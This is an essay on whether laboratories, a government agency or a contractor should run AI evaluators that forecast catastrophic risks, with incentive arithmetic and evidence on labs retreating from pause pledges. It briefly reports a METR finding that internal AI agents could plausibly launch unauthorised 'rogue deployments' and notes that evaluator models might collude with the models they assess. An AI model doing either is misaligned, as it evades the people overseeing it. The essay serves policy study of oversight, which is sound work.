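# Who Should Run AI Risk Forecasters: Laboratories, a Government Agency or a Contracted Third Party

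## What a forecasting evaluator is and who might run one

A forecasting evaluator is an AI system or a panel of people that reads an AI laboratory's internal material and estimates how likely certain disasters are. A laboratory here means a company that trains the most capable AI models, which US laws often call a "frontier developer". The disasters include an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. Either could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

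In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposed using such forecasts to decide when government should step in. A regulatory step, most naturally a pause, would follow once the forecast probability of a disaster passed a level fixed in advance (a trigger). The short note reports no trial of the scheme, and its forecasting data come from public questions, not from inside a laboratory.

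### How the scheme would work

A government agency or another outside body builds a set of evaluators on top of frontier models. Each evaluator gets read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory. The evaluators run on secured machines with no outbound network connection, because a model made by one laboratory may be reading a competitor's secrets. They output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator to review. Abaluck wants several evaluators of different origins because a single model might collude with the models it assesses, and he would not tell laboratories which ones are in use.

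Each evaluator then makes its own forecasts, assuming that the laboratory goes ahead with its current and planned research. These conditional forecasts give the probability of an event if the laboratory takes a stated action. Abaluck writes P(biodisaster | deployment) for the probability of a biological disaster given that the laboratory deploys a model, and suggests horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Comparing the horizons shows when the evaluator expects the risk to arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gives 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%. Only 0.6 of the 3 percentage points fall in the first six months, so the regulator has some months to demand safeguards before most of the danger arrives. The probabilities also can't fall as the horizon lengthens, because anything that happens within three months has also happened within six. If they do fall, anyone can spot the mistake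 without knowing any biology.

A dashboard tracks the forecasts over time, and a rule written beforehand reduces the forecasts for several risks to one headline number. Abaluck mentions taking the largest. When the number passes the trigger, frontier development pauses and people carry out an extensive audit. He does not specify whether the pause applies only to the laboratory with the high forecast or to all laboratories.

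Work restarts only after the forecast *conditional on restarting* has fallen for a fixed period. A pause by itself lowers the unconditional probability of harm, because nobody is training or releasing anything new, so a regulator who relied on that probability might lift the pause while restarting was still as dangerous as before. The conditional forecast should fall only if something else has changed, such as better safeguards or a reassuring audit.

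Abaluck would also place legal duties on laboratories above some threshold of computing power or capability. They would have to keep auditable records, admit the evaluators, and obtain authorisation for training runs and deployments whose forecast risk exceeds a set level. Wilful concealment that materially impairs oversight would bring escalating penalties, up to loss of authorisation and criminal liability.

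Nobody can wait for catastrophes to test the forecasts, so the evaluators would also forecast events that happen often, such as model release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. They might also forecast how much models can speed up the training of other models. Abaluck cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview made the training code of a small neural network run about 52 times faster, while a skilled human made it run 4 times faster, and asks whether evaluators could predict such figures for future models. Until AI forecasters match superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts), he would add less frequent human forecasts. The gap between AI and human forecasters has narrowed since June. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top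 humans on ordinary questions, though experts think they still trail on conditional questions, which are the kind this scheme needs.

### Writing a forecast that someone can settle

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two prediction markets where traders bet on events and a written rule decides who wins. He gives a five-part template and fills it in for GPT-7, a hypothetical future OpenAI model:

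| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access (any customer's software can call the model) before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor |

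The forecast applies only if OpenAI releases the model without the safeguards he has in mind. These are training the model to refuse requests that would help with biological weapons, identity checks on customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and tiers of access. If OpenAI adds them, the forecast lapses and the regulator learns nothing from it about the release that actually took place, so whoever writes the questions needs a second question about a release with safeguards.

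The difference between the two answers may not show how much protection the safeguards provide. OpenAI might skip them only if its own tests had shown GPT-7 to be useless for biology. The forecast for a release without safeguards would then be low, but that wouldn't mean the safeguards were pointless. Astral Codex Ten describes the general problem, which is that a conditional forecast also reflects whatever made the condition come true. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of how regulation would change the risk are in principle more relevant to a decision, but he settles for conditional forecasts because forecasts of regulation's effect depend heavily on the details of each regulation.

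The example also has two smaller problems for anyone administering it. The question has no fixed horizon, because a release in the first days of January 2028 leaves about seventeen months until the deadline, while a release at the end of May leaves twelve. The causal clause also combines two different tests. "But-for" means that the deaths would not have happened without the model, and "substantial contributing factor" is looser. The template doesn't specify who would judge which test applies after an attack, a decision that would probably require help from usage logs that OpenAI holds.

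### Forecasts in place of demonstrated capabilities

Rules for dangerous models have mostly been based on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that capability thresholds are the usual way of setting acceptable risk in the field. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the logic of such thresholds. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In the paper's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, for instance over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice, and that terrorists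 be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone run a copy.

Abaluck objects that capabilities already achieved may be poor proxies for danger, or may show up in tests only after a dangerous change in something nobody measured. Events in 2026 partly support his concern about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo recommends evaluators with inside access, and it has an interest in that recommendation because it is moving into embedded evaluation itself. The incident is evidence for looking earlier, but it does not show that doing so would have produced a good probability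 estimate.

The two approaches also overlap. Carnegie Endowment allows for a "buffer", in which safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near, and this is already a rough forecast. It also quotes a version of OpenAI's safety framework that covered models "forecasted to reach" a high level of risk. Abaluck adds a number, which forecasts harm in the world instead of a property of the model. That forecast depends partly on whether governments control the sale of synthetic DNA and how well the developer guards the model, so a model with a dangerous skill might get a lower forecast than a less skilled one.

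That number is harder to defend than the result of a capability test, because a second team can repeat the test but not the year to June 2029. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that such figures come from no validated model or method, and that a policymaker who acts on them must be able to explain them to the public. Sealed explanations make the figures hard to explain publicly, even if the reader trusts the forecasts.

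Abaluck relies on economic theory to justify slowing development rather than banning it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that scales up a technology that may prove good or bad and cannot be scaled back down. The firm and the regulator learn from the scaling and from the passage of time, and the firm may know more. The firm's payoff is *u = g(v)*, where *v* is society's payoff and *g* is an increasing convex function with *g*(0) = 0, so the firm weighs gains more heavily against losses than society does. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the technology's level in each period, using its own information to set the cap and revising it as it learns. The firm faces no penalty unless it exceeds the cap, in which case the penalty is infinite. If the technology has finitely many levels, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that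 a regulator would still have reason to keep later. A pause is a cap held constant for a while. However, the theorem takes the regulator's information as given, so it does not support the claim that AI forecasts are good information.

### Four roles and two claims about oversight

Abaluck argues that "labs themselves have too little incentive to reduce existential risk." He writes that laboratories could pilot a forecasting programme, but that external regulation is ultimately necessary. He says either a government agency or a third party under contract to the government should administer the programme, with regulatory triggers tied to the forecast probabilities. He also lists the laboratories' duties.

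He gives his reason in one line elsewhere in the note, saying that companies do not fully internalise the downside risk to society. Part of the harm is therefore an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who decides. If he is right, this is a reason to regulate from outside, but it does not settle whether a government should hire staff or a contractor. It also leaves open an arrangement he never discusses, in which the laboratory hires a private assessor that the government has licensed.

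Oversight covers several jobs that can go to different bodies. The laboratory trains models and supplies the records. The evaluator is an AI system that reads the records and states probabilities. The operator builds and runs the evaluators and is accountable for them, because an AI system cannot be held accountable. The regulator is the public authority that can give the laboratory binding orders. One agency might be both operator and regulator, or the regulator might receive forecasts from an operator it does not control.

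The nearest precedent, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), involved no regulator. METR, a nonprofit, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models, those models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. It concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The summary gives no probability for this. Any company could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its information.

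Outside assessors have since gained more access inside laboratories. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. All of these are invited assessors, meaning outsiders whom a laboratory admits on terms it has agreed to.

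Legislators have been working on a different model, the licensed verifier, which US bills call an independent verification organization. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California's governor signed a law on standards for such bodies in September 2026. At the federal level, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would require laboratories to retain a verifier licensed by a government centre. Transformer read the draft as giving nobody the power to make a laboratory follow the verifier's recommendations, though a congressional aide said that the bill as introduced would provide that power.

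| Role | Abaluck's proposal | METR's pilot | Draft federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Several AI models | METR's staff | The verifier's auditors |
| Operator | Government agency or its contractor | METR, by agreement with each laboratory | Licensed verifier, which the laboratory retains |
| Regulator | Public authority that can refuse authorisation | None | Federal centre, which licenses verifiers but cannot enforce their advice |
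| Result | Probabilities tied to a trigger | Verbal judgement | Audit with recommendations |

### The founder's decisions, in order

Someone setting up a forecasting body has to settle the following questions, and the early answers narrow the later ones. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that who builds and validates a risk model cannot be cleanly separated from its technical design, so a founder should expect to revise earlier answers.

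1. Which events to forecast, and conditional on which actions. Until the questions exist on paper, nobody can tell what material the evaluators need to read.
2. Who can act on a forecast, and under what law. A trigger with no regulator behind it is a press release.
3. Who operates the evaluators: an agency, a contractor, a licensed verifier or, for a pilot, the laboratories.
4. Who selects the operator, who pays it and who can dismiss it.
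5. What the evaluators may read, where they run, and which models to build them on.
6. How to test the forecasts before anyone relies on them, and against which human forecasters.
7. Where to set the trigger, whom a pause binds and what ends it. This has to come after testing, because a level that suits a well-calibrated evaluator would stop harmless work if the evaluator habitually overestimates, and would miss real danger if it underestimates.
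8. What the operator publishes, who re-checks a random sample of its work, and what protects it from capture, the slow drift towards serving the laboratories it oversees or its political masters.

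## Working out whether a laboratory has enough reason to reduce existential risk

Abaluck asserts that laboratories have too little incentive to reduce existential risk, but his note contains no model of how a laboratory decides. His case for outside operators depends on this claim, so the claim is worth checking with arithmetic.

### The release decision as a calculation

Suppose a laboratory can release a model now or spend some months making it safer first. Releasing now brings a gain *G*, mostly from sales that would otherwise come later or go to a rival, and adds a probability *q* of human extinction. Let *V* be what the laboratory itself would lose in that event, and *L* what everyone would lose. A laboratory that counts only its own money releases early if

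*G* > *qV*,

while society's expected loss is *qL*. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| *G*, the laboratory's gain from releasing early | $20bn |
| *q*, the added probability of extinction | 0.1% |
| *V*, the laboratory's own loss (the whole value of the company) | $1tn |
| *L*, everyone's loss (8 billion people at $1m each) | $8,000tn |
| *qV*, the laboratory's expected loss | $1bn |
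| *qL*, society's expected loss | $8tn |

The laboratory releases because its $20bn gain exceeds its expected loss of $1bn. It would hold back only if *q* rose above *G*/*V*, which is 2%. The laboratory also has too little reason to spend on safety. A measure that halves *q* saves the laboratory $0.5bn in expected losses and saves society $4tn, so the laboratory would refuse to pay $600m for it.

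Nobody can put a precise dollar value on extinction, but society's expected loss exceeds the laboratory's gain by so much that the imprecision matters little. The figure of $1m per life is low by official standards. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies value an American life at about $10m when they write safety policy, which would make *L* ten times larger. *L* also leaves out everyone not yet born. Even if *L* were a hundred times smaller, society's expected loss would be $80bn, still four times the laboratory's gain.

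### Damages that nobody can collect

The law usually narrows the gap by making people pay for the harm they cause, which pushes *V* up towards *L*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models what happens when the harm is larger than everything the injurer owns. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because he would pay $30,000 either way.

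In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident costs *ℓ*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. Suppose the injurer is risk-neutral and must pay for every accident he causes, but has assets *y* smaller than *ℓ*. He then minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and if his assets are small enough he takes no care. He also goes ahead with a dangerous activity whenever its benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, which is the laboratory's release rule with the cost of care added. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

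So limited assets lead to too little care and also to too much dangerous activity. Safety rules address only the lack of care. A firm that complies with them pays nothing for the remaining danger, and it still takes on projects that society would rather do without. Abaluck's authorisation requirement goes further, because the regulator can refuse the project itself. Shavell also points out that fear of prison can restrain people who have too little money at stake, although criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

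The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took due care owes nothing. Suppose a disaster would leave the courts still working and cost the laboratory the same $1tn in damages. Under strict liability, where the laboratory pays regardless of fault, the $600m safety measure cuts its expected damages by only $0.5bn, so it doesn't buy the measure. If a court would accept the measure as due care, the laboratory avoids the full $1bn in expected damages and buys it. This works only if the court knows what due care is. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects that negligence law only pushes developers to adopt established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

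Nobody could sue a laboratory after an extinction, so Weil proposes charging laboratories for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, which causes each of them $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would total $10m. If the jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average, the expected cost of that risk would be $2bn, and each victim would receive another $20m in punitive damages.

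But Weil's $1tn catastrophe is far smaller than extinction. With *L* at $8,000tn, the same 0.2% would produce a $16tn bill, and the laboratory would again pay its $1tn and go bankrupt. Near-miss damages could still change its decision, because near misses may be much more common than disasters. If releasing early carried a 2% chance of a near miss that cost the laboratory everything, the expected bill would be $20bn, enough to cancel *G*.

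This is still a proposal. Weil acknowledges that US doctrine reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. He also concedes that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely and, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that it might lead companies to eliminate near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophe. Compulsory insurance could give an insurer a financial stake as well, but Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe that care.

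### Racing against rivals

The analysis so far has left out rival laboratories. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can catch up by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

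In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when these two effects balance, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stays at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams *n* or their enmity *e* increases, and rises with *µ*, because skill matters more than risk-taking when *µ* is high.

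The paper gives formulas for two other cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or all teams know everyone's. Putting numbers into them gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 78% |
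| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 67% |

These percentages are useful only for comparing columns, not as forecasts, because the model assumes a single race, one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. In the first three columns, teams that also know their rivals' capabilities run at least as much risk as teams that know only their own. The last column is an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues point out. When enmity is low and taking risks brings a large advantage, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

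The information result matters to an operator because rivals could learn from some of the operator's forecasts how close the race is. For example, a laboratory that saw the evaluators' forecast of a competitor's unreleased benchmark scores would learn roughly what the teams in the bottom row learn. Where rivalry is fierce, this is a reason to keep such forecasts from the laboratories until the AI models are released.

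### Safety that everyone shares

Even without a race, one laboratory's restraint removes only part of the danger. Suppose five laboratories each add 0.1% to the probability of extinction, for a total of about 0.5%. If one holds back, it gives up $20bn and the total falls to about 0.4%. The reduction is worth $1bn to each of the five laboratories, but the other four pay nothing for it. Economists call such a reduction a public good because it benefits people whether or not they pay.

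Weil describes safety research as a public good too, and cooperation between laboratories could help to fund it. A technique that cost $3bn to develop and removed 0.1 percentage points of risk would be worth $1bn to any one laboratory but $5bn to all five, so none would develop it alone, but they might develop it together. Cooperation would do less to encourage restraint, because even if the five acted together to protect their combined interests, the $5bn they saved would not make up for forgoing a $20bn release. A founder should therefore expect laboratories to agree on shared research more readily than on slowing down.

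### Owners and staff would die too

Extinction would kill the people who run the laboratory, but this probably gives it only slightly more reason to be careful. Counting 10,000 owners, staff and close relatives at $10m each adds $100bn to *V*, which raises the laboratory's expected loss from $1bn to $1.1bn. *V* would have to reach $20tn to stop the release, which would take 1.9 million people at the same value.

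But companies don't decide by adding up the lives of their staff, and the objection is much stronger when applied to the one person in charge. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how the value of a year of life changes with income. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about six times that. How the multiple grows with wealth depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money stops adding to a person's well-being. The multiple rises very slowly at *γ* = 1 but roughly in proportion to consumption at *γ* = 2, which makes rich people very protective of their lives.

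Suppose a chief executive consumes 1,000 times the average, has 40 years left to live and owns 2% of the laboratory, and would gain $400m from an early release. Under Jones's formula, a 0.1% chance of death costs him about $21m if *γ* is 1, so he releases early. If *γ* is 2, it costs him about $11bn, so he waits. Self-preservation could therefore be enough to restrain a very rich founder who is cautious about his own life, even if he gives no weight to the lives of the other 8 billion people.

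This restraint depends on his estimate of *q*. If he puts it at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the cost at *γ* = 2 falls to about $112m and he releases. His incentives are then adequate, but his forecast may be wrong, and an independent forecast would help him even if nobody could give him orders.

Rivalry can also outweigh self-preservation. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which every team loses everything if there is a disaster. Two teams that know each other's strength still run a 42% risk of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, because each team then considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. A chief executive who thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway has even less reason to wait, since waiting would not save his life.

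### Customers who want safe products

Reputation has an advantage over damages as an incentive, because customers can leave before any disaster happens. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* made a related objection to the racing model, arguing that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. That is surely right for ordinary reliability, since a business won't pay for an AI agent that deletes its files. A laboratory that fixes the fault makes its agent safer and increases its sales.

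To include this in the calculation, let *r* be the chance that releasing early leads to an embarrassing incident and *R* the business the laboratory would lose as a result. It now releases only if *G* > *qV* + *rR*. With *R* at $200bn, a 5% chance of an incident adds $10bn to the expected cost, which is not enough to stop the release, but a 10% chance adds $20bn, which is enough to stop it.

Whether reputation works therefore depends on how often something visibly goes wrong and whether the remedy also makes extinction less likely. Weil raises the same doubt about near-miss damages, since the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to prevent the largest ones. A laboratory could stop its agents deleting files without learning whether a future model would help someone start an epidemic, and its customers would be just as satisfied. Reputation is a good reason to leave everyday product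 faults to the market but a weak reason to leave extinction risk to it, because customers cannot punish a laboratory for a danger they cannot see.

### A careful laboratory in front

Some people argue that a careful laboratory reduces the total risk by staying ahead of reckless ones. The racing model gives this some support, because a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At *e* = 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8. However, adding a team increases the danger both when teams know everyone's capabilities and when they know nobody's. All teams in the model also have the same preferences, so it can't show what an unusually careful entrant would contribute.

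Suppose a careful laboratory's release adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and a reckless rival's adds 0.3. If the careful laboratory stays out and the rival releases, the risk is 0.3%. If the careful laboratory releases and thereby stops the rival with probability *d*, the risk is about 0.1% + (1 − *d*) × 0.3%. Its release therefore lowers the total risk only if *d* is greater than one third. If the rival releases anyway, the careful laboratory has raised the risk to 0.4%.

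Any laboratory can claim to be the careful one, and none knows enough about its rivals to estimate *d*. An evaluator with access to all of them might do better. It could forecast the risk if this laboratory releases and if it does not, though comparing conditional forecasts requires the usual caution. The argument is sound in principle, but the laboratory that benefits from it should not judge whether it applies.

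### Benefits that the laboratory does not collect

The calculation so far has compared the laboratory's gain with society's loss. This is unfair to the laboratory because it leaves out what other people gain from its products. Economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) examined American business from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators kept only a minuscule share of the benefits of new technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate as about 2.2%. If that share applied here, a $20bn gain for the laboratory would mean a gain of about $900bn for society.

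Society's decision then looks less extreme. It should accept an early release if *q* is below $900bn divided by $8,000tn, which is about 0.011%. At 0.1% it should still wait, because the expected loss of $8tn is more than the $900bn benefit. A laboratory takes too much risk if it counts a larger share of the benefits than of the losses. Here it counts 2.2% of the benefits and 0.0125% of the losses (*V*/*L*), so it is still biased towards risk by a wide margin.

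This would not hold for every disaster. If courts could take the laboratory's whole $1tn, the two shares would be equal for a disaster costing about $45tn, and the laboratory would be too cautious about anything smaller. The biological attack in Abaluck's template kills at least 1 million people, a loss of $10tn even at $10m per life, so the external-cost argument could imply that the laboratory would be too cautious about an attack of that minimum size. In practice, a plaintiff would have to prove negligence and trace the attack to the model. If the laboratory expected to pay only $20bn, it would count just 0.2% of the losses and would again be too reckless. Liability law therefore matters a good deal for disasters of this size, but no change in it would close the gap between the two shares for extinction.

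The 2.2% is also an average over many industries, not a figure for AI. Some of the $20bn may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival, and society gains little when they switch. The benefit to society of releasing early could therefore be well below $900bn.

### How much risk society should accept

Jones's work suggests that waiting is not always society's best choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he estimates that if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-time extinction risk of up to about 35% would be worth taking at *γ* close to 1. The acceptable risk falls to 4.9% at *γ* = 2 and 1.9% at *γ* = 3, because extra consumption adds less and less to well-being. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk would rise to 29% at *γ* = 2 and 26.5% at *γ* = 3. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both reduce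 a person's chance of dying, so they trade off directly.

These figures are far above 0.011% because Jones compares having AI with never having it, while a laboratory or a regulator usually chooses between releasing now and releasing later. He notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, but delay can also do great harm. On his assumptions, a year without the medical gains adds 0.5 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying. If only people now alive count, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction would therefore justify a delay of at most a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. One laboratory holding back one model is unlikely to set medicine back by that much, but a pause across the whole industry, which Abaluck's note leaves open, might. A regulator would need a larger risk to justify ordering such a pause.

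In his later paper Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming development goes ahead. Someone who values her life at $10m would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). How much is worth spending depends on how much it reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with extinction risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about effectiveness. Without counting future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. In 33% of runs the best level was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

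Jones concludes that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities". This agrees with Abaluck, but Jones's simulations do not test it, because they model a single representative person who decides for everyone and include no laboratories. The simulations support heavy spending on safety without identifying who should pay for it, and they do not measure how far laboratories fall short of that spending.

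### How good an outside operator has to be

Abaluck's claim that laboratories have too little incentive holds for extinction on almost any plausible numbers, but they still have some. The laboratory in the example would stop voluntarily once *q* passed 2%, while society would stop it at 0.011%. A trigger improves on the laboratory's own choice only if it is set between those two levels. Abaluck gives a 10% chance of extinction within a year as a clear case for immediate action. A trigger that high would restrain only laboratories that were racing or disbelieved the forecast, because any other laboratory would already have stopped.

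Even if the market fails, a government would not necessarily do better. Shavell warns that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules. Weil adds that a regulator has to estimate the danger earlier than a jury does, without the evidence that a system's failure would provide. Officials also have their own interests, and they would not personally bear *L* or collect the $900bn.

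We can use the same invented numbers to work out how accurate the forecasts must be. Suppose that one early release in 100 carries the 0.1% risk and the other 99 are harmless. Allowing all of them costs society $8tn in expected losses. Blocking all of them avoids that loss but gives up about $90tn in benefits, so a regulator who could not tell them apart and blocked them all would do far more damage than the market. Now suppose that evaluators catch the dangerous release 80% of the time. This is worth about $5.7tn to society, net of the lost benefits of that release. Every 1% of harmless releases that they also stop costs $0.9tn, so the evaluations do more harm than good if they stop more than about 6% of harmless releases.

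An agency and a contractor would both have to meet that limit, and the incentive argument gives no reason to expect either to meet it more easily. The argument does count against giving a laboratory the final say over its own evaluators, because even a laboratory with excellent forecasters would earn $20bn by overlooking the one release that mattered.

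## Checking the argument against what laboratories have done

If the arithmetic above is right, laboratories will guard against dangers that customers, courts and regulators can see, and neglect the rest. This prediction is specific enough to check against what laboratories have done.

The argument gains support if a laboratory abandons a safety promise once the promise becomes expensive, or tightens its safeguards only after an embarrassing failure. Evidence against it would include a laboratory giving up a substantial amount of money over a danger that nobody outside knew about, keeping a costly promise after its rivals have dropped theirs, or reporting a failure that nobody else would have found. Acts that cost little, such as publishing a safety policy, are weak evidence, because a laboratory with no concern about extinction would still publish one if its customers liked to see it.

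The argument holds even if everyone is sincere. A chief executive who wants to slow down, but would lose too much by doing so while rivals carry on, has too little incentive in Abaluck's sense.

### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which risks it considers intolerable and what it will do about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not published one.

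Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause unilaterally if its models came too close to a danger threshold. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, weakened this to a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

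These retreats are the strongest evidence for the argument. The pledges constrained the laboratories little while dangerous models were far off, and the laboratories gave them up as such models came closer. Some cited competition, as the racing model would lead us to expect. A defender of the laboratories can reply that a lone pause would achieve little, or would hand the lead to a less careful company. If so, that supports Abaluck's point that laboratories acting separately won't stop.

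Anthropic at least made its retreat easy to see. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison of old and new text for every revision since version 2.2.

### Scores for keeping promises

Several groups have tried to measure the laboratories' conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split eight promises that companies made to the US government starting in 2023 into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale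 risks, had seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators and then averaged their grades.

| Study | What it scored | Evidence up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' public evidence of keeping their White House promises | December 2024 | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The content of 12 safety frameworks | 2025 | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
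| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies' policies and conduct | 3 June 2026 | On a scale up to 4.3: Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01; three companies failed |

Only the first study directly tests whether companies kept their word, and its results are mixed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 60%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero. That fits the prediction, since protection against theft is expensive and customers can't see it. But companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in public, and the scores don't separate those with no defences from those that don't disclose them. Some of the sixteen also barely develop models.

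In the second study, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the twelve would have scored 54%, but the best actual score was 34%. At least one company could afford each practice, so cost alone is a poor excuse for the gap. The paper concedes that low scores may be natural in a young field. It also found the commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them.

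The *AI Safety Index* is the most current of the three, though its evidence ends before the July incidents. Its reviewers graded "existential safety" lowest of the six subjects, with D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D for Google DeepMind and F for the other six companies. The grades depend on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and the institute says it can't verify what companies report. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so part of the grade measures agreement with a policy position.

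### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

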